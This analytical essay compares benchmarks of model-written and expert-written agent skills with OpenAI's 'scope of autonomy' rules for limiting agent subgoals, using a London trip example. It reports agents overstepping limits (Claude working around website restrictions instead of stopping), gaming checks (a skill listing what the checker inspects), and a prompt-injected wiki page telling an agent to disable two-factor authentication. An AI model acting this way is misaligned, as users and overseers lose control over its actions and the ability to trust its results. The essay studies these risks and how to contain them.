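Unsurprisingly, self-written skills didn't help much. The same model wrote and used them, with no extra source of information, whereas an expert could pass on knowledge that the model lacked. The loss is harder to explain, so Li and colleagues read the records of about a dozen runs, mostly ones where results with and without the skills differed sharply.

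The most common problem was that the solver never used the skills. In 10 of the 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, it didn't list, read or mention them. Codex had opened the expert-written skills in 99% of its runs, so the experiment may have made the self-written skills harder to find. Much of the loss also remains unexplained. Codex's pass rate fell by 11.3 points, but skills that the solver never opens shouldn't change its pass rate.

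With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes interfered with solving the task, because the creator and the solver shared a single run. In one task, the agent had to convert a 3D scene into another file format. The creator made a correct file and checked it, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it was instructed not to solve the task. The run ended while the creator was still writing the skill, before the solver had produced anything. Without skills, the same agent passed this task.

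When a solver did use a self-written skill, it could repeat the creator's mistakes. Another task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The creator assumed that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters, labeled this a "critical gotcha", and wrote a script that converted the units by a factor of 1,000. In both runs the solver used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by three orders of magnitude, although every other step was correct. The expert-written skill for this task includes a warning not to assume millimeters.

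The procedure did not require the creator to test the script before passing it on. Voyager, by contrast, added a program to its library only after the program had worked at least once in the game.

Ten days after these runs, the organizers changed the checking program to also accept the answer in millimeters. The task was evidently somewhat ambiguous, which makes the creator's mistake less serious, but it was still wrong to present a guess as a fact.

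The audit's clearest success for a self-written skill isn't good evidence either. The task was to repair a web app, and the agent passed with the self-written skill but not with the expert's. The creator had worked in the same environment the checker would later examine. Its skill named the faulty components, listed every page element the checker would inspect, and gave a sequence for the repairs. The benchmark's rules prohibit experts from writing such a skill.

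### How far to trust the comparison

Self-written skills did badly in this experiment, but factors other than their quality could have contributed. Claude Code wrote new skills for every run, in the solver's own environment, while Codex and Gemini CLI wrote them once per task and reused them. Claude Opus 4.7 ran at "max" effort with self-written skills but only at "high" without skills, which should have favored the self-written skills unless the extra effort went into writing them. The audit was small and concentrated on extreme cases, so it can't show how common each problem was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reflects poor content, solvers' trouble finding the skills, and interference between creator and solver.

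In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, self-written skills lowered scores by only about one point. Li and colleagues don't say why the loss has grown. The tasks have changed a little. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), 79 of the current 87 were also in an earlier set of 86, some in a different form.

A change in the set-up is the more likely reason. The software behind the earlier benchmark could run only one continuous session, so Li and colleagues replaced it to let the creator and the solver work separately. An agent that writes a skill and then solves the task in the same session still has everything it worked out along the way, so the skill hardly matters. A fresh solver has to find the skill and rely on what it contains. If this explains the larger loss, the newer experiment is the better test, because skills are meant for other agents to use later.

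### When expert skills hurt and generated ones help

Expert-written skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drops, 7.4 points each, were on scheduling exams and detecting stolen data in network traffic. These drops are weak evidence of harm. Each task was run 54 times with skills and 54 times without, so a drop of 7.4 points means four fewer successes, and across 87 tasks a few drops of that size could occur by chance.

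The records of these runs suggest some plausible causes. Some skills prescribed an elaborate optimization method where a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a good approach that the model would have chosen on its own, or directed it to a tool it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute all of these problems to skills that give one correct procedure without indicating when to use it. An HTN author would deal with this by writing a precondition and a second method for the remaining cases. Li and colleagues similarly propose a header stating what resources the procedure requires, where it applies, and what simpler procedure to fall back on.

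In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found that generated skills did better than handcrafted ones. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills, such as writing database queries and editing spreadsheets. Each skill has a handcrafted version, adapted from public sources, and a version generated by a language model. Of 13 models, 12 completed more tasks with the generated version. On average, the 13 models completed 34.1% of tasks without a skill, 34.1% with the handcrafted version and 36.8% with the generated one.

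The two versions differed in scope as well as authorship. The handcrafted skill for database queries covers only converting an unfamiliar database into another format, while the generated one is a general reference on the subject. When a single skill has to serve many tasks, a general reference is more likely to contain something useful. In SkillsBench, where contributors matched the skills to each task, short and medium-length skills added about 20 points and the longest added less than one. Only five tasks had skills that long, however. A model also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks in AFTER, which may have favored skills written by a model.

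Belikova and colleagues put the skill directly into the prompt and allowed the model one response, without tools. The model could not leave the skill unopened, so this setup isolates the effect of the skill's text better than SkillsBench does, but it is further from how agents use skills in practice.

*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks. One model writes skills from a code repository or a set of long documents, and another, always MiniMax-2.5, gets three attempts at each task using those skills. Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of generating skills, each with six different models as the writer.

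| Skills | Tasks from code repositories | Tasks from documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| Generated with a simple prompt | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Generated with the best method on average | 14.4% | 25.0% |

Even the best method added less than two points, and results varied a lot depending on which model wrote the skills. With another method, GPT-5's skills raised the success rate on document tasks to 31.2%, while some of MiniMax M2.7's skills more than halved the rate on code tasks.

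This comparison has no expert-written skills, so it can't show whether people would have done better. But Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if an agent could solve it with a reference skill, which they had generated and then revised repeatedly using test results. Every task therefore had a workable skill, though some of the revised skills may contain answers. The five methods had to produce their skills without seeing the tests.

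Feedback also helped in Belikova and colleagues' study. After Codex revised the handcrafted skills once, the share of tasks completed rose by 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points for three models of different sizes. In further experiments, agent systems revised skills using records of earlier attempts. Hermes lowered the score on new tasks by 1.4 points when it used records from a single task, but raised it by 18 points when it used records from five. EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on the one task it had practiced and lost 2.7 on new ones.

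Skills could also specialize by profession. When a skill for PDF files was revised using project managers' tasks, results on those tasks improved by 11.7 points. But when Belikova and colleagues used a skill revised for project managers on data scientists' tasks, or the reverse, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed to extract data. HTN-MAKER's methods similarly depended on its example plans.

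### Competence and authority

All three benchmarks score whether the agent's output passes a test. They therefore measure whose instructions help an agent pass, but an organization needs to know more than that before deciding who should write the instructions.

Suppose a company's refund skill requires a manager's approval for anything over $500. An agent that skipped the manager would still get full marks on a test that checks whether the customer received the right amount. A model-written skill without the approval step might even score higher, because the agent would have one less thing to get wrong. Like the ban on hitchhiking in the travel domain, the approval step exists for a reason outside the goal that the test checks. If models come to write skills that pass more tests than experts' skills do, that will weaken the case for paying experts to explain how floods are calculated, but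 the company couldn't use those results to decide whether to keep the approval step.

The results for expert-written skills don't show that experts controlled what the agents did, either. The models left the skills unopened in about a quarter of the runs, and the checking programs tested the result rather than whether the agent had followed the instructions. An expert who writes a skill only proposes subgoals to the model, so to make the manager's approval compulsory, the company would have to set up its payment system to refuse large refunds without it.

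A skill is an ordinary file, so people can read, correct or delete it much more easily than they can a habit that a model learned in training. Anthropic points out that teams can keep skills under version control, and that product managers and analysts are already writing them. It is therefore practical to review a skill, including one that a model wrote, before any agent uses it.

Such a review matters more for a skill than for a plan made for one task. An agent that wrongly assumes millimeters in its own plan spoils one calculation, but if it puts the assumption in a skill, every later agent that uses the skill may repeat the mistake, as both solvers did. A model that writes skills for others is closer to an HTN domain author, although no agent has to follow what it writes.

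Automatic revision can take people out of this process. The software that Belikova and colleagues built adopts a revised skill if its score on validation tasks improves by a fixed margin. If those tasks didn't test for the manager's approval, a revision that dropped the approval step could pass. The software keeps every version and can restore an earlier one, so a person could undo the change, but only after noticing it.

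## OpenAI's scope of autonomy: written limits on an agent's subgoals

A skill helps only with tasks that its writer foresaw, at least in outline. For other tasks, an agent has to work out its own steps, and a user who wants to limit them has no written procedure to rely on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, addresses this with a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement between the user and the agent that limits which steps the agent may choose on its own.

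OpenAI added the rule in September 2025 to cover agents that can act in the world, such as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agreement to the "Scope of Work" between a consultant and a client. The consultant doesn't need approval for every phone call but can't double the bill without asking. OpenAI considers it impractical for users to confirm every step of a job like booking a trip or coordinating a software rollout.

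### What a scope contains

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, a scope defines which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause and ask. Side effects include spending money or time and using someone's data or accounts. The scope can also cover trade-offs, such as whether a faster flight is worth another $200.

Sometimes the product's design sets the scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT is connected to a user's code editor, with an option switched on that applies changes automatically. When the user asks it to fix a memory leak, it edits the code straight away because the product and its settings already allow it to.

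For more complex jobs, the agent and the user negotiate a scope. OpenAI suggests recording it in a partly structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, restrictions on those tools, the maximum cost, the latest time, and free text. OpenAI's definition of a scope lists permitted subgoals first, but the form has no separate field for them, so they would have to go into the free text, which is the hardest part for a program to check.

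Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent has to stop until the user confirms a new scope. This would have halted an agent like BabyAGI, whose loop had no natural end. The timer limits how long an agent can pursue a bad subgoal, but the agent can still make a mistake within a few minutes, such as buying the wrong plane ticket.

The agent has to stay within its scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the job within the scope, or a broader one would give a much better result, it has to ask. In October 2025 this rule had root-level authority, the highest level in the Spec, so users and developers couldn't switch it off. They could still agree to a very broad scope.

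### The October 2026 revision

The newest version of the Spec dates from October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces OpenAI's note on it, which lists new or revised guidance on side effects, context and oversight but no change to the scope rule. A short note could easily omit a small change in wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

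OpenAI did change some neighboring rules. Under one of them, the agent should minimize side effects and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI moved this rule from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an AI model, that it made no practical difference. This assessment is plausible because users could already accept side effects, such as non-refundable tickets, when they agreed on a scope.

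The revision also relies more on the model's judgment. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, states that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can handle situations their instructions don't cover. This could undermine a fixed scope, because an agent that is good at guessing what its user wants may seem to have less reason to ask. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By that standard, an agent that is 95% sure its user would pay for a more expensive hotel still has to ask before booking it.

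### The London trip

OpenAI illustrates a negotiated scope with a business trip to London from March 15 to 18. The user mentions meetings near Canary Wharf and wants a hotel in that area, flights from San Francisco, and ground transportation, all booked through the user's saved travel account. The user has already told the agent to go ahead, but the agent first lists what it intends to do and asks for corrections.

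| Subgoal or limit | Who proposed it | Does the user see it before approving? |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, hotel near Canary Wharf, ground transportation | User | Yes |
| Use of the saved travel account | User | Yes |
| Arrival on March 15 | Agent, from the user's dates | Yes |
| Non-stop flights if possible | Agent | Yes |
| Budget of $4,000 | Agent | Yes |
| All reservations within 24 hours | Agent | Yes |
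| Which airline, flight and hotel | Agent | No |
| Order of the bookings, and whether they are refundable | Agent | No |

The user named the main subgoals, but the agent drafted the scope, including the budget. An HTN planner uses the methods its author wrote, whereas this agent proposes the limits on its own work. The Spec's ranking of instructions gives the model's messages no authority, so the budget takes effect only when the user accepts it. Still, a user who expected to spend $2,500 might well accept a $4,000 budget without thinking about it.

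With the list, the agent asks for permission to start booking if it can find an itinerary that fits. The list isn't a plan, because the agent hasn't chosen any flights or hotels yet. If the user agrees, the agent can spend $3,900 on flights and a hotel the user has never seen.

Even the visible items can have consequences that are easy to miss. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so arriving on March 15 probably means leaving on March 14, which isn't on the list. The user also wrote "I need meetings near Canary Wharf", which could be a request to arrange the meetings. The agent takes it as a reason for the hotel's location, which is the more natural reading, but if it's wrong, the user has to notice that arranging the meetings is missing from the list.

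The agent doesn't propose any conditions for pausing, although a scope is supposed to include them. The general rule would require the agent to ask before exceeding the budget, but wouldn't clearly require it to ask before booking a 5 a.m. flight. The 24-hour limit is the closest thing to a shutdown timer, but it is a deadline for finishing, and nothing in the list covers what happens if the agent misses it.

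One 2026 proposal is to assess an agent's autonomy by where its goals and tasks originate. By that measure, the London agent has little autonomy over the purpose of the trip and much more over the budget and the choice of flights. Counting its actions would not show this difference, since one agent might make 50 bookings that a user asked for and another might make a single booking for a trip that was its own idea.

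### Listing breakdowns and bounding them

HTN methods list the permitted breakdowns of a task, while a scope puts bounds on whatever breakdown the model produces. Let T be the permitted tools, C the maximum cost and D the latest time. Apart from restrictions on particular tools and anything in the free text, a scope allows every plan a₁, …, aₙ for which

- each action aᵢ uses a tool in T,
- cost(a₁) + … + cost(aₙ) ≤ C, and
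- the last action finishes by D.

This is stricter than a list of permitted tools, because a limit on time or fuel would stop an agent from driving a truck around town for hours. Methods can still impose requirements that these three conditions can't, such as buying a ticket before getting off the bus.

An HTN planner can't use a good option that its designers forgot to include in its methods, while an agent with a written scope may choose a bad option that the people who agreed on the scope forgot to rule out.

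Hitchhiking from Phoenix to San Francisco is an example. A scope that sets only a $100 budget and a deadline allows it. If the user cuts the budget to $10, buses and trains become too expensive and hitchhiking may be the only option left, so a tighter limit can push the agent toward something the user likes even less. The user could permit only buses and trains, but that comes close to specifying methods again. Adding "no hitchhiking" to the free text also works, but only if someone thinks of it. Riding without a ticket is easier to exclude because the Spec has separate rules against breaking the law.

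A scope has one clear advantage over the 1998 travel domain because the traveler gets to approve the limits. A student with ten dollars could agree to hitchhike. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The developer of a travel app could therefore still rule out hitchhiking for all its users.

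### Goals that the instructions don't entail

Under a separate rule in the October 2025 Spec, "No other objectives", the model may pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions". OpenAI names several goals it must not adopt, including selling subscriptions, avoiding shutdown, accumulating computing power or credentials, and enforcing laws or morality.

The "entailed" rule makes more sense as a ban on new ends than as a literal test, which would exclude most useful subgoals. A request for a trip to London, for example, doesn't entail a non-stop flight, since a flight with a stop would also get the user there. Read as a ban on new ends, the rule lets the agent look for a non-stop flight for the sake of the user's trip, but not start collecting air miles for its own purposes.

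Understood this way, the rule doesn't clearly exclude harmful means to a legitimate end. In Erol and colleagues' driving example, getting a license became a subgoal because driving required one. Similarly, an agent that can't log in to a booking site might adopt the subgoal of finding somebody's password. It would use the password only for the user's trip, and OpenAI allows the model to consider things like credentials when they are strictly instrumental to its instructions.

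Nobody knows in advance which subgoals an agent will come up with, but some kinds are dangerous in almost any task. The scope rule therefore prohibits hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification unless the model's instructions explicitly authorize them.

Less dramatic subgoals are harder to list. OpenAI gives the example of a user having trouble with a peer. The model can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must not contact the peer on its own to resolve the problem. Although that might work, the user asked for advice.

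Subgoals can also come from a third party. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has added steps to the page, including one that turns off two-factor authentication. The agent should ask the user before making any changes. By default, text from web pages and tools has no authority, but here the user has delegated some to the wiki. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that relevant tool outputs can have implicit authority if this fits the user's intent. The agent therefore has to judge which of a page's instructions its user would want it to follow.

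### Passing the scope to sub-agents

If an agent has permission to create sub-agents, it must make sure that they work under the same scope, along with any outside parties and any further sub-agents that these create. All of them must respect later changes, including a request to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds that the model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction.

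Giving every sub-agent a copy of the scope isn't enough when a limit applies to a total. Suppose the London agent assigns flights, the hotel and ground transportation to three sub-agents. If each has its own budget of $4,000, they can spend $12,000 together without any of them breaking its limit. What the user approved was

flights + hotel + ground transportation ≤ $4,000.

The lead agent could let all three sub-agents draw on one account, or it could divide the money beforehand, for example into $2,500, $1,200 and $300. Dividing it fits better with OpenAI's advice to keep an agent's access to a minimum, because a sub-agent that looks for hotels doesn't need to be able to buy flights. But the lead agent would then be setting limits for the others that the user may never see.

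Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility. Under OpenAI's rule, the lead agent stays responsible for keeping everyone it delegates to within the scope. It can do this fairly well with copies of itself, whose tools and instructions it may control. It can pass the user's limits on to an outside travel agency's booking agent and cancel the order if necessary, but it can't make that agent comply.

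### Approving a plan

Some coding agents, such as Claude Code in plan mode, study the code and propose steps, then start editing only after the user approves. ChatGPT has had a weaker version of this since March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking. This model can show a plan when it starts work, and the user can redirect it as it works, but the plan goes ahead if the user doesn't respond.

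A user who approves a plan knows more than one who approves the London scope, because the plan shows the steps. But a plan goes out of date. In the SymPy repair, the agent decided to check every parent class only after its first fix had failed, so a plan written at the start wouldn't have included this step. The user must either answer many requests to approve such changes or let the agent make them without approval. A scope is less affected by this problem, because the budget and deadline still apply after the agent changes its plan.

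Both kinds of approval depend on the user reading what the agent proposes. OpenAI warns that a scope with too many confirmations could lead people to approve every request automatically, though the Spec gives no figures on how often this happens. OpenAI advises focusing on the most consequential uncertainties, which for the London trip would mean asking about the budget and travel dates rather than which airport train to take.

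The plan an agent shows the user may also leave out much of what determines its actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The user can still judge whether the proposed steps are acceptable, but is less likely to see why the model chose them or what it will do if they fail.

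### When a limit blocks the task

A scope matters most when the agent can't finish the job within it. If every hotel near Canary Wharf is full, the agent is supposed to tell the user and ask whether another area would do. It shouldn't open an account on another booking site or pretend to be the user on the phone.

Evidence from another company's models suggests that agents don't always stop at such a point. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of the reported cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases don't show how often Claude stops properly when something blocks it, and they don't directly test OpenAI's rule, which OpenAI didn't write for Claude.

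Training may contribute to this. If the reward depends only on completing the task, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that finds a workaround may get the full reward.

Some of the incidents occurred during evaluations, where a model might assume that its actions have no real consequences. OpenAI's Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the situation looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, this is a root-level rule in the 2026 version.

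OpenAI acknowledges that a written rule doesn't guarantee the behavior. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do. Training can lag behind the text and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, it might learn to ask permission in cases that resemble the London trip without learning to respect limits in general.

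OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can cover everything that matters. It lists "respecting scopes of autonomy" among the broader skills and dispositions that autonomous systems will increasingly need. This brings OpenAI somewhat closer to Anthropic, whose published constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz contrasts that approach with the Spec's rules of action and thinks the 2026 revision, if anything, made the two approaches more different.

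In the London case, a strict rule requires the agent to ask before booking a hotel one street outside the agreed area. An agent with good judgment could book it without asking and would usually be right that the user doesn't mind. The strict rule is a nuisance here, but it makes a mistake easier to identify, since anyone can compare the hotel's address with the agreed area. If the agent relies on judgment instead, a user who objects has to argue about what it should have known. Rules still don't remove the need for good character, because a model has to interpret a rule and be disposed to follow it.

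### Limits outside the model

A more reliable response to workarounds is to have the harness enforce the limits, so that they don't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI recommends recording scopes in a structured form partly so that its platform can check and enforce them. The parts of the London scope differ in how easily a harness could do this:

| Part of the scope | Possible check outside the model |
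|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Give the agent no other tools |
| Restrictions on tools | Reject any booking that doesn't use the saved travel account |
| Maximum cost | Use a payment card with a $4,000 limit |
| Latest time | Cancel the agent's login after 24 hours |
| Permitted subgoals and other free text | A person or another model has to interpret them |

The first four checks work whatever subgoals the model comes up with, as long as it can't get around the harness. Anthropic imposed the same kind of limit after its incidents when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was effective, but it also ruled out useful tasks such as booking a trip to London, which an agent can't do without internet access.

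*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes a more selective rule, under which an agent must get new authorization whenever its task changes materially. Soto's reason is that an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still produce workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. The surrounding system, rather than the agent trying to finish the job, would decide whether the new action is permitted.

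This would probably catch the agent that opens an account on another booking site, because the harness can detect a new website or account. Deciding which changes are material is harder. If the agent has to report them itself, it may leave out the ones that matter. If the harness asks about every new web page, users will soon approve the requests without reading them.

Some changes of task are also hard to detect. If the suitable hotels are full, for example, the agent might book a bed in a hostel dormitory near Canary Wharf. It would use the same website and account and stay well under the budget, so none of the first four checks would stop it. To prevent the booking, the user would need to have specified a private room, or a reviewer would need to recognize that a business traveler probably wants one.
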